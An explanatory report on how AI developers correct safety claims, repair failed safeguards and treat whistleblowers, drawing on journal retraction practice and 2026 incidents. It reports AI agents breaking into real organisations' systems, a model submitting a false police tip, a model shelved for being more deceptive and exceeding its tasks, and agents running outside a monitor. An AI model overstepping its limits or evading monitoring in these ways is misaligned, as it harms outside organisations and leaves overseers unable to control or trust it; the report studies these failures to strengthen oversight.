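| Retraction | Readers cannot rely on the findings, or there is clear evidence of misconduct such as plagiarism | It normally stays online, marked as retracted |
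| Withdrawal | The author stops the paper before publication | It never enters the record |

The first three tests follow COPE's guidance, as Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* and Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* describe it. The definition of withdrawal comes from Oppenlaender's *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026), though preprint sites also use the word for papers they have already posted.

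COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) state that retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish authors. Unreliable findings can result from honest error as well as misconduct, so an editor can retract a paper without deciding who was at fault. This avoids the main problem with using a misconduct procedure on the invented developer's figure.

Changing 99% to 87.1% is a simple correction only if the conclusions still hold. If the developer's risk report argues that the agents are safe because almost everything they do is monitored, the developer needs to retract that argument too. COPE applies the same logic to a review article whose conclusions rely on work that a journal has since corrected or retracted.

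COPE recommends that journals publish an expression of concern when a credible concern about a paper will take some time to resolve, such as several months. The journal can later leave the paper unchanged, correct it or retract it, or keep the notice permanently if nobody can resolve the concern.

Under COPE's rules, the journal's editor makes the final decision on a correction, unless the editor has a conflict of interest. The publisher may help investigate, but leaving the decision to the editor limits the influence of business interests. An AI developer that publishes its own risk report acts as author, editor and publisher.

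### How long retraction takes and how well it works

Oppenlaender compared 46,087 retractions by ten publishers. The median time from publication to retraction ranged from 41 days at IEEE to 1,568 days (4.3 years) at PLoS. Elsevier's median was 558 days and Springer Nature's was 643. These figures include the time before anybody noticed a problem, so they overstate how long the publishers took to respond to complaints.

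IEEE acted quickly but gave little explanation. The Retraction Watch database labels 9,526 of its IEEE entries as giving limited or no information about the reason. Readers of these notices learn that they shouldn't trust the paper, but they can't tell whether the same fault affects other work.

*Retractions in Rheumatology* found a median time to retraction of 18 months, with 31% of retractions taking more than three years. Retractions for data errors took a median of 13 months, compared with 18 for misconduct. Misconduct may be harder to detect, or editors may have been waiting for an institution to decide who was to blame. COPE now advises editors not to wait for an institution's investigation or for uncooperative authors, but it still sets no deadline. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has exposed many unreliable papers, told Retraction Watch that a notice should appear within a few weeks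 of the decision.

Retraction reduces citations but does not end them. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) compared 11,788 retracted biomedical papers with similar papers from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers had received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. This ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 the year after that. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) found that 53% of a random sample of 397 retracted papers were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction.

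Some of those later authors may have cited a paper to criticise it, or finished writing before the retraction. But Mohasel Arjomandi cites earlier research in which only 5.4% of the passages citing retracted papers mentioned the retraction, so most readers of those passages would have had no warning.

### The IPCC and the Himalayan glaciers

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a report stating that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, not from peer-reviewed research. Almost three years later, in January 2010, the IPCC acknowledged that the estimate was poorly substantiated but stood by its broader conclusion that glaciers were losing mass.

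The InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, then reviewed the IPCC's procedures. That October, the IPCC's chair proposed a draft protocol for handling errors, and the IPCC (2011) adopted a final version the following May. It amended the protocol in 2013.

The protocol covers only errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote. It does not cover newer research or differences of opinion. The false 99% would qualify because a complete log would have revealed the error at the time, but the dispute over whether to halt the agents would not.

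For an error in a chapter, the steps are as follows:

1. The IPCC's secretariat receives the claim and enters it in a tracking system.
2. The secretariat acknowledges the claim and sends it to the current co-chairs of the working group responsible for that part of the report.
3. The co-chairs and the group's bureau, its elected leadership, decide whether to act. They close the case only if all of them agree that no action is warranted. Otherwise, they consult the chapter's lead authors.
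4. If the authors accept the error, staff correct a misprint directly. For anything more serious, the authors draft an erratum, with help from a review team if they lack the expertise, and the bureau approves it.
5. If the authors deny the error, they explain why in writing. The co-chairs have two months to appoint an initial review group, which has another two months to answer.
6. If that group finds an error and the authors still disagree, the IPCC's chair has two months to appoint an independent committee. It must include at least three experts who had no part in drafting the chapter and no leading role in the old or current assessment. They also have two months.
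7. The secretariat tells the person who made the claim how the case ended, and the IPCC posts any erratum online.

The two-month limits in steps 5 and 6 add up to eight months, and the protocol sets no time limit for the first decision or for attempts to reach agreement. That is too slow for a figure that people rely on every day, and the protocol has no equivalent of an expression of concern to warn them in the meantime.

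Two of its features would still suit an AI developer. Before posting an erratum, the co-chairs must check whether it affects the summaries that policymakers read, because few policymakers will open the chapter itself. Authors can delay a correction by refusing to accept an error that the independent committee has found, but the IPCC then publishes a "Contested Erratum" describing the claimed error and the parties' failure to resolve it.

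The protocol is less helpful to someone who is nervous about reporting an error. On its *Error Protocol* page, the IPCC asks for the person's full name, telephone number, organisation and country, as well as the page and line of the suspected error. An outsider who has read a public report can usually give these details safely, but the hypothetical engineer might not want to.

### The MIT paper on AI and scientific discovery

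In late 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), a paper about an AI tool that a large company had supposedly given to 1,018 scientists. The paper reported that the tool led them to discover 44% more materials. It had not been peer reviewed, but a witness cited it in testimony to Congress within weeks.

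On 5 January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist not involved in the research, e-mailed Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists who had championed it. Dugan and Lahart report in the Wall Street Journal article *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that Elkan doubted a company with such valuable software would keep quiet about it. The professors looked into the matter and took it to MIT's disciplinary committee in February.

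MIT announced its conclusion on 16 May. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT had told the author to ask the preprint repository arXiv to withdraw the paper, but the author had not done so. The university therefore made the request itself, and also contacted the journal where the author had submitted the paper. arXiv's administrators withdrew the paper on 20 May, 135 days after Elkan's e-mail.

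Dugan and Lahart report that the author told other students that the data were real and that only the agreement to use them was fake. Corning and 3M, the two companies Elkan had thought large enough to fit the description, denied running the experiment or sharing data.

MIT did several things well in its correction. It named the paper, gave a date and told readers plainly not to rely on the findings. It also kept the outcome of the disciplinary case confidential, as student privacy law required. An AI company could likewise tell the public that a figure is wrong without disclosing anything about the staff who produced it.

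MIT should have said something publicly before May. The student presented the work at an online workshop on 5 March, while the review was under way. On 27 March the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, published a report on generative AI at work. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists that report among the documents connected with the case. A short notice in February that MIT was examining the data could have warned the Service's researchers without accusing the student of anything.

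The correction has reached at least some copies. On Cassyni, a site for recorded research talks, the title of a Toner-Rodgers seminar now begins with "WITHDRAWN", and the page links to MIT's statement. The repository's record still shows the abstract with its findings, next to a note citing concerns about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements. Keeping the abstract is right, because anyone who follows an old citation finds the warning instead of an empty page.

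### Google's chip design paper

MIT could disown its student's paper because nobody there still defended the data, but Google has defended its disputed paper throughout. In June 2021 Nature published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, in which Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described an AI method for arranging the components of a computer chip. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as human experts' on all the key measures. Google used the method to design its own AI chips.

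Satrajit Chatterjee, another Google researcher, led a team that compared the method with existing software and wrote a paper disputing its superiority. Google refused to let the team publish, saying the rebuttal did not meet its standards, and dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022. Chatterjee sued, alleging that Google had retaliated against him for objecting to claims he believed were fraudulent. Google said it had dismissed him for cause. The lawsuit was a poor way to correct the original paper, because a court could decide why Google dismissed him without deciding whether the method works.

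In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tried to reproduce the method in Google's Nature paper and found that human experts, a commercial tool and an older optimisation technique generally did better. That September, Kahng retracted his favourable commentary, which Nature had published alongside the paper, and Nature added a note to the paper warning readers that its performance claims were in question.

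Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had not run the method properly, because it had skipped pre-training, in which the system trains on earlier chips, and had used far less computing power. Critics answered that Google had not released its pre-trained model, so outsiders could not have used it. They also complained that the chips used for the main results were proprietary. Some critics had interests of their own. Igor Markov, who published a long critique, worked for Synopsys, which sells chip design software.

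Nature removed its warning in September 2024 and published an addendum in which the authors gave more detail about their method. The paper was not retracted, and Markov and Google's researchers were still arguing in print that November.

Google's use of the method is good evidence that it is useful, but not proof that it beats the best alternatives given the same time and computing power. Outsiders can test that only on chips that both sides can share. The journal could at least warn readers while it investigated, and Google could not stop it. But Google controlled whether its own employees' rebuttal appeared, and a developer has the same control over an internal objection to a safety claim that is never submitted to a journal.

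### Corrections by AI developers and evaluators

Most AI safety claims appear in documents that journals don't publish. For example, a developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe its tests, abilities and risks, and can edit the card at any time without telling anyone. When judging a correction, it helps to ask whether readers could see the change, whether it was dated, whether it gave the cause, and whether it reached the people who had relied on the old claim.

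When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, a chart in the launch broadcast misstated a safety result. It gave the model a 50% rate of deception on coding tasks, while the company's written announcement gave 16.5%. Sam Altman publicly admitted the mistake the same day and later briefly explained it as human error by tired staff. The correction probably missed many people who had watched the broadcast but did not follow Altman's posts. The error made the model look worse than it was, so OpenAI had good reason to fix it quickly.

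In April 2025, Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model's high score from the evaluator LMArena, which ranks models by asking people to choose between pairs of answers. However, LMArena had tested a special version of the model, tuned to produce answers that people like. Within days LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and added the public version to its ranking, where it placed far lower. The correction did well on visibility, date and cause, and readers could inspect the evidence. But LMArena depended on its own posts and press coverage to reach anyone who had already chosen the model because of its score.

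The missing filters led Anthropic to correct its February 2026 risk report. This correction mattered more for safety because it changed the risk rating. Anthropic made the change visible and gave a specific cause. In a case like this, readers need to know how long the old rating had been wrong, as well as the date of the new one. Developers should directly tell readers such as METR, which reviewed another section of the same report in May, about the correction.

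Corrections now have to reach AI systems as well as people. Gracia estimated that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that the collection doesn't mention the retraction for 79% of them. In a separate test, Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of EU law. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When both versions were dated and the correction was labelled, the four larger models chose it 99–100% of the time. The labels made the test easy, and Gracia did not measure their effect in training data. Still, a correction on a separate page can easily get lost when somebody copies the original, which is a good reason to put the notice in the document itself.

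### A model notice

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks for much of what an AI developer's notice would need. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* guidance requires a prominent label, links in both directions between a retraction and the original, and a stated reason. The invented developer could publish the following, with equally invented dates:

> **Correction to our statement on agent monitoring, published 14 October 2026.** On 3 June 2026 we said that our monitor reviews 99% of our AI agents' actions. It reviewed 87.1% of them, so about 128,800 of every million actions went unreviewed, not 10,000. We had counted only the actions that reached the monitor, and 12% of all actions never reached it. We are still investigating why. The gap existed by 3 June and lasted until 12 October, when we rerouted the missing actions. We do not yet know when it began. Our June risk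 report relied on the old figure when it rated the risk from unreviewed actions as very low. We withdraw that rating and will publish a new one by 11 November. Our finding that the monitor reviews 99% of the actions it receives still stands. We have told our board, the external reviewers of the June report and every customer to whom we gave the old figure. The original statement remains online with this notice at the top. Anyone who thinks this correction is wrong or incomplete can write to the board's safety committee, which took no part in preparing it.

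A developer will be most tempted to leave out the paragraph on conclusions. Without it, readers would learn that a percentage had changed but might still trust the risk rating based on it. The notice doesn't mention the engineer. COPE's guidance allows a journal to credit the person who raised a concern only with their permission, and in a small team even "an employee told us" could identify someone.

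The developer should warn readers before October. Once somebody has confirmed that the engineer's count is credible, the developer can add one dated sentence to the June statement: "We are checking evidence that this figure is too high, so please do not rely on it for now." This would not tell an attacker which actions escape the monitor.

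## Repairing a failed safeguard and telling those affected

A correction notice warns readers about a failed safeguard, but the developer also has to fix the safeguard and contact anyone the failure harmed. Among the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026, those with the clearest dates show that the companies took far longer to find an incident than to tell the people affected.

### Seven steps after a failure is confirmed

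In the invented case, suppose the engineer has reported the gap, and on Monday 28 September a reviewer outside the monitor team confirms it from a complete log. The work could then go as follows:

1. Contain. That day, the developer cuts off the agents that bypass the monitor from outside systems and adds a warning to its June statement.
2. Search for other instances. From 29 September, staff go through the unreviewed actions for harm already done. They also check whether agents bypass any of the company's other safeguards.
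3. Notify those harmed. If the search shows on 1 October that an agent altered a customer's files, somebody phones the customer by 2 October.
4. Repair. On 12 October, engineers route the missing actions through the monitor. The case stays open until they also know how agents came to run outside it.
5. Test the repair. On 13 October, someone who did not build the repair draws 1,000 random actions from the complete log. Before the repair, about 129 of them would have gone unreviewed, and now about 10 should. The tester repeats this in November, because staff will have started new agents by then.
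6. Publish. On 14 October, the developer publishes its correction notice.
7. Record who accepted any remaining risk. The head of safety signs for letting the agents run from 28 September to 12 October, and again for the 1% of actions that the repaired monitor still misses. Each entry gives a reason and an end date.

The steps overlap. The head of safety accepts a risk on the first day by letting the agents run, and a customer with damaged files needs to know before the search is finished.

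### Delays in four disclosures

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth break-in in September. The other two cases are a false tip that a Claude model sent to a police website and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* describes the false tip. The Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and are in Australian time.

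| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Told those affected | Made public | Days to find | Days from finding to telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude intrusions | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 85 to 114 for the earliest | 3 |
| Fourth Claude intrusion | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | 182 to 242 | At most 39 |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72 | 9 |
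| Medicare portal | 19 June | 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 54 | 29 |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that same day and had identified three intrusions by the next day. It had not looked earlier because neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, knew the test machines could reach the internet. OpenAI's disclosure led a competitor to find its own failures, which is a good argument for publishing early.

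By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious intrusion, the model had taken credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic was right to send its warnings before it had finished investigating, because an organisation can't replace stolen credentials until it knows they were stolen.

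The police learned of the false tip 81 days after Anthropic's model submitted it, and Anthropic itself didn't know about it for the first 72. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* explains that the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards, and its July review had concentrated on hacking tests. A spam filter stopped the tip from reaching investigators, but the police still called the delay unacceptable.

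OpenAI staff found the Medicare intrusion 54 days after it happened, during a retrospective review of agent activity. The company had begun that review partly because of the Hugging Face hack, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The Australian government did not learn of the intrusion for another 29 days. This second delay is harder to excuse than the first, because a short warning does not require a finished investigation. The total delay was 83 days; TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives 84 because it mixes US and Australian dates.

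OpenAI also e-mailed its warning about a "security vulnerability" to the wrong inbox, one where members of the public send cybersecurity tips to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the e-mail arrived, so the government was responsible for part of the delay. A phone call to the agency's head of security would probably have saved several days.

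*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Australia's investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the agent. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI took about a week to notice the Hugging Face hack, by which time the threat was over and someone had alerted the FBI. Victims often can't detect these intrusions themselves, so they depend on the developer to search its records and tell them.

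### Deadlines for disclosure

In mid-September, OpenAI introduced a process that lets any employee flag suspected model misbehaviour. Its safety and alignment teams then assign each case to one of three tracks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, particularly those involving third parties, can take longer. OpenAI may publish a preliminary notice before an investigation ends, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.

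Slower publication makes sense when an outside organisation still has to fix the flaw that an agent used, but it is no reason to delay a private warning. The two deadlines cover only publication, so a developer needs a separate and much shorter deadline for telling the people affected. US officials said on 9 October that they now required AI companies to notify them, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

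The new deadlines should still help with cases that OpenAI already knows about. OpenAI had known since 25 May about at least two of the first six cases it published in September, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. It used to collect several cases before publishing, but now publishes individual cases even if it has not fully fixed the behaviour.

A disclosure deadline does not speed up detection. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of its October cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. The company also has to decide what counts as an incident. It knew that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but did not disclose this, later explaining that the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Global News'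 *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that the company acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

### Searching widely and explaining the cause

Anthropic's first search was fast, but it relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR's external investigation. The missed runs included the January intrusion.

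Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known intrusions again, which is some evidence that it worked. It found no others as serious. But Claude was judging the conduct of Claude models, so a person should at least check a random sample of the transcripts it cleared.

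OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expected this to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*.

Anthropic also had to correct its explanation of the July intrusions. It had first described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. After further tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It admitted that it should not have relied on the models' writing to make such strong claims about their beliefs.

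Waiting until September to publish would have avoided this overclaim, but it would also have kept the incidents secret for six more weeks. It is better to publish what happened at once and label the cause as provisional. In its July post, Anthropic did say that the account reflected its current understanding, but it also called the newest model's behaviour encouraging because the model had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When Anthropic later reran the episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack.

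### Stopping an activity until the repair works

After the July disclosure, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and paused its own for a shorter time. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what Anthropic did before restarting them. The company built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to leave its test environment and alerts a person, and it moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It also asked outside testers to verify that isolation before every evaluation. Some high-risk training environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand.

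On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed the police tip and other unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company also expanded its restrictions on live internet access across internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. Anthropic judged that these cases had done little harm, so it apparently acted because of their number and variety. The restrictions may make some tests less realistic, but they help protect outsiders from failures that Anthropic has not yet found.

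On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October, after internal tests showed that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to exceed its authorised tasks (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or telling users what work it had done. The model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

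The safeguard worked here, because testing caught the problem before the model reached users. But shelving the model did not repair it, and OpenAI still had to find out why a newer model was more deceptive than an older one. The week before, the company had also paused training its most capable models on tasks that involve external tools. Parekh (2026) writes in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* that this was its second pause in training those models since July. The first pause may have ended too early, or the second may have had a different cause.

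### How repairs fail

A repair can be too narrow. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July but seems to have kept running the web test that had produced the false police tip five days earlier. It ended that test only on 28 September, 67 days later. Both tests gave a model live internet access with too little supervision, though the access was accidental in the cyber evaluations and intended in the web test. A team asked to fix "the cyber evaluations" could do so fully and never look at the web test. After the police tip, Anthropic added a further validation check for future testing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

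A repair can also fail because nobody tests it. When Anthropic tested its monitors against the three July intrusions, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a classifier used in its coding products would have blocked only two of the three. Monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the intrusion that worried Anthropic most. Without the test, the company might have assumed that all of these worked.

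By October, Anthropic's newer detection tools had blocked every website case it replayed. This test is necessary but easy, because the developers knew the cases in advance. A harder test would use incidents they have never seen.

Changing the models was only a partial repair. In a simulated version of one intrusion, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic was unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and which other safeguards must compensate for it.

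Sometimes a repair improves the measured result without improving the behaviour. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty accidentally applies to the model's written reasoning as well. The model may then stop mentioning its shortcuts without taking fewer of them, and anyone who looked only at the written reasoning would think it was improving.

In the spring, Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning. It traced the fault to several misconfigurations and froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of those environments for various faults and reinstated them only once they were fixed. This response was closer to what ISO calls corrective action than patching each misconfiguration would have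 been.

Repairs also stall when nobody is responsible for finishing them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. In response, it tightened the criteria for dismissing a warning. Reviewers should also have to record their reason for each dismissal so that someone else can check it.

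Even a repair with an owner can be marked complete without being done. In September 2023, internal auditors at Services Australia found that the agency was not assessing suspected data breaches within the 30 days the law allowed, and recommended a central register. The following month, the agency reported that the recommendations were closed. But iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the national audit office had not verified that the agency carried them out. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by letting only the tester mark a repair complete.

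Anthropic's July and August posts describe many repairs but don't name anyone who accepted the remaining risk. The company need not publish a name, but its internal record should contain one. In the invented case, the head of safety signs for the risk from the 1% of actions that the monitor still misses, and that acceptance expires on a set date. If the head of safety leaves before then, a successor has to sign for the risk or pay for better monitoring.

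## Protecting the person who reports

Because of the hypothetical engineer's report, the company has had to issue a public correction and withdraw a risk rating. Some colleagues may be grateful, but others have had to explain to the board why they missed the gap, and one of them may write the engineer's next performance review.

### What retaliation looks like

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines retaliation to include direct forms, such as dismissal, demotion, harassment or a cut in responsibilities, and subtler ones, such as a pattern of isolating someone who raised a concern.

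Subtler retaliation can be as effective as dismissal at stopping someone from pursuing a complaint. A manager might move the engineer to another project, withdraw their access to the logs and stop inviting them to the monitor team's meetings. The engineer would keep their title and pay but could no longer check whether the repair worked. Contractors are even easier to remove, because the company can let their contracts run out.

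Each of these steps has an ordinary explanation. Smaller meetings run better, projects need staff, and people who change teams usually lose access to their old systems. OpenAI's definition also excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some such exception is needed, since people who report real problems can also do poor work. But a manager who wanted to punish the engineer would probably do it through a bad review, so an investigator has to find out why the manager acted.

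Evidence can help show whether an engineer's poor reviews were retaliation for a report. It matters whether the manager knew about the report, whether the reviews got worse only afterwards, how the manager treated colleagues who behaved the same way, and whether the explanation for the reviews has changed over time. The employer holds nearly all the records that would show these things. Whistleblower statutes differ in how much each side must prove, but under any of them a reporter without the records starts at a disadvantage.

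In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had leaked. According to thezvi, Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive after she opposed the release of erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denied. OpenAI may have been right each time, but outsiders could not check the reasons it gave.

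### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR during the outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Balesni also worked on the incident. Wang co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team questioned several employees, including these three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in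 Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the hack. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) dates the first press report of the dismissals to 1 October.

The researchers had been raising a concern about the subject of the leak. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, which lets people look for signs of bad intentions. The three feared that new designs would let models reason while writing down fewer steps. In August, Balesni and others proposed that companies agree to avoid designs that hide the reasoning. Balesni says that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. Korbak had also complained internally that METR would not get enough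 access.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree about most of the rest. The researchers gave their account in interviews and in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). OpenAI gave its account to reporters and in a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

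| Point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | They never shared any outside the company. | They mishandled sensitive information and broke policy more than once. |
| The rules | Policies for the METR investigation were still taking shape, and they followed the norms of the time. | The policies were clear. |
| Signal | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. | It had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason. |
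| An executive's e-mail | Wang opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. | The access itself was not the problem. |
| Motive | Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for raising safety concerns. | The decisions had nothing to do with raising concerns or speaking out. |

All three say they never received a written explanation. Korbak's account of what he heard has become more specific. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post of 8 October, in which he wrote that OpenAI had cited the way he communicated with METR but had given no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He later told the Journal that OpenAI had objected to "unsanctioned channels", and both he and Balesni said its leaders had cited the disappearing messages. These accounts are compatible, because METR had contracted Greenblatt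 for the investigation, but they suggest that Korbak knew rather more about the company's reasons than his first post implied.

OpenAI's account is still vague. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. In a statement to the US public broadcaster NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, it said the problem went beyond work with an outside evaluator and mentioned a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe the breach. The researchers had heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, but wrote that nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them, which makes the allegation hard for them to rebut.

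The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI was investigating a real leak, and it questioned other people too. Disappearing messages would worry any investigator, though they also removed records that might have cleared the researchers. But OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety staff at the same time without publicly identifying any information they had mishandled.

### What happened afterwards

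In a letter on 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They wanted the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers for sharing safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

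The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR or restrict outside reviewers. OpenAI did not drop METR, and on 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first outside organisations to work inside the company.

The fear of restricted access was better founded. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments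 and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the terms and that Apollo could request more access. Neither publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). The dispute does not show why OpenAI dismissed the three, because a company worried about secrets would restrict reviewers whether or not it had also retaliated.

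### When enforcing secrecy looks like punishment

OpenAI had a legitimate secret to protect. Even the researchers thought the September article did harm, because it undermined their work to get companies to limit designs that hide a model's reasoning. But people who explain safety problems to outsiders often have to discuss sensitive systems, and they build trust through frequent, informal contact, which a security team looking for a leak will also notice.

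OpenAI's policy does little to separate the two. It lists using unapproved communication channels and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. It protects staff who report to outside authorities, but its examples are all government bodies, such as regulators, the police and Congress. METR is a nonprofit, so an employee who talks to it has to rely on permission from managers. The policy also forbids retaliation for taking part in an investigation, but doesn't make clear whether this covers outside investigations.

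An employer's refusal to explain why it dismissed someone is only weak evidence of retaliation. Suppose outsiders initially think retaliation and honest enforcement are equally likely. If a retaliating employer would withhold details 90% of the time and an honest one 70%, silence raises the probability of retaliation only from 50% to 56%. An honest employer may keep quiet to protect secrets, a continuing investigation or the privacy of the people it dismissed. thezvi, who is generally critical of OpenAI, accepts that there are legal, ethical and practical obstacles to sharing such reasons.

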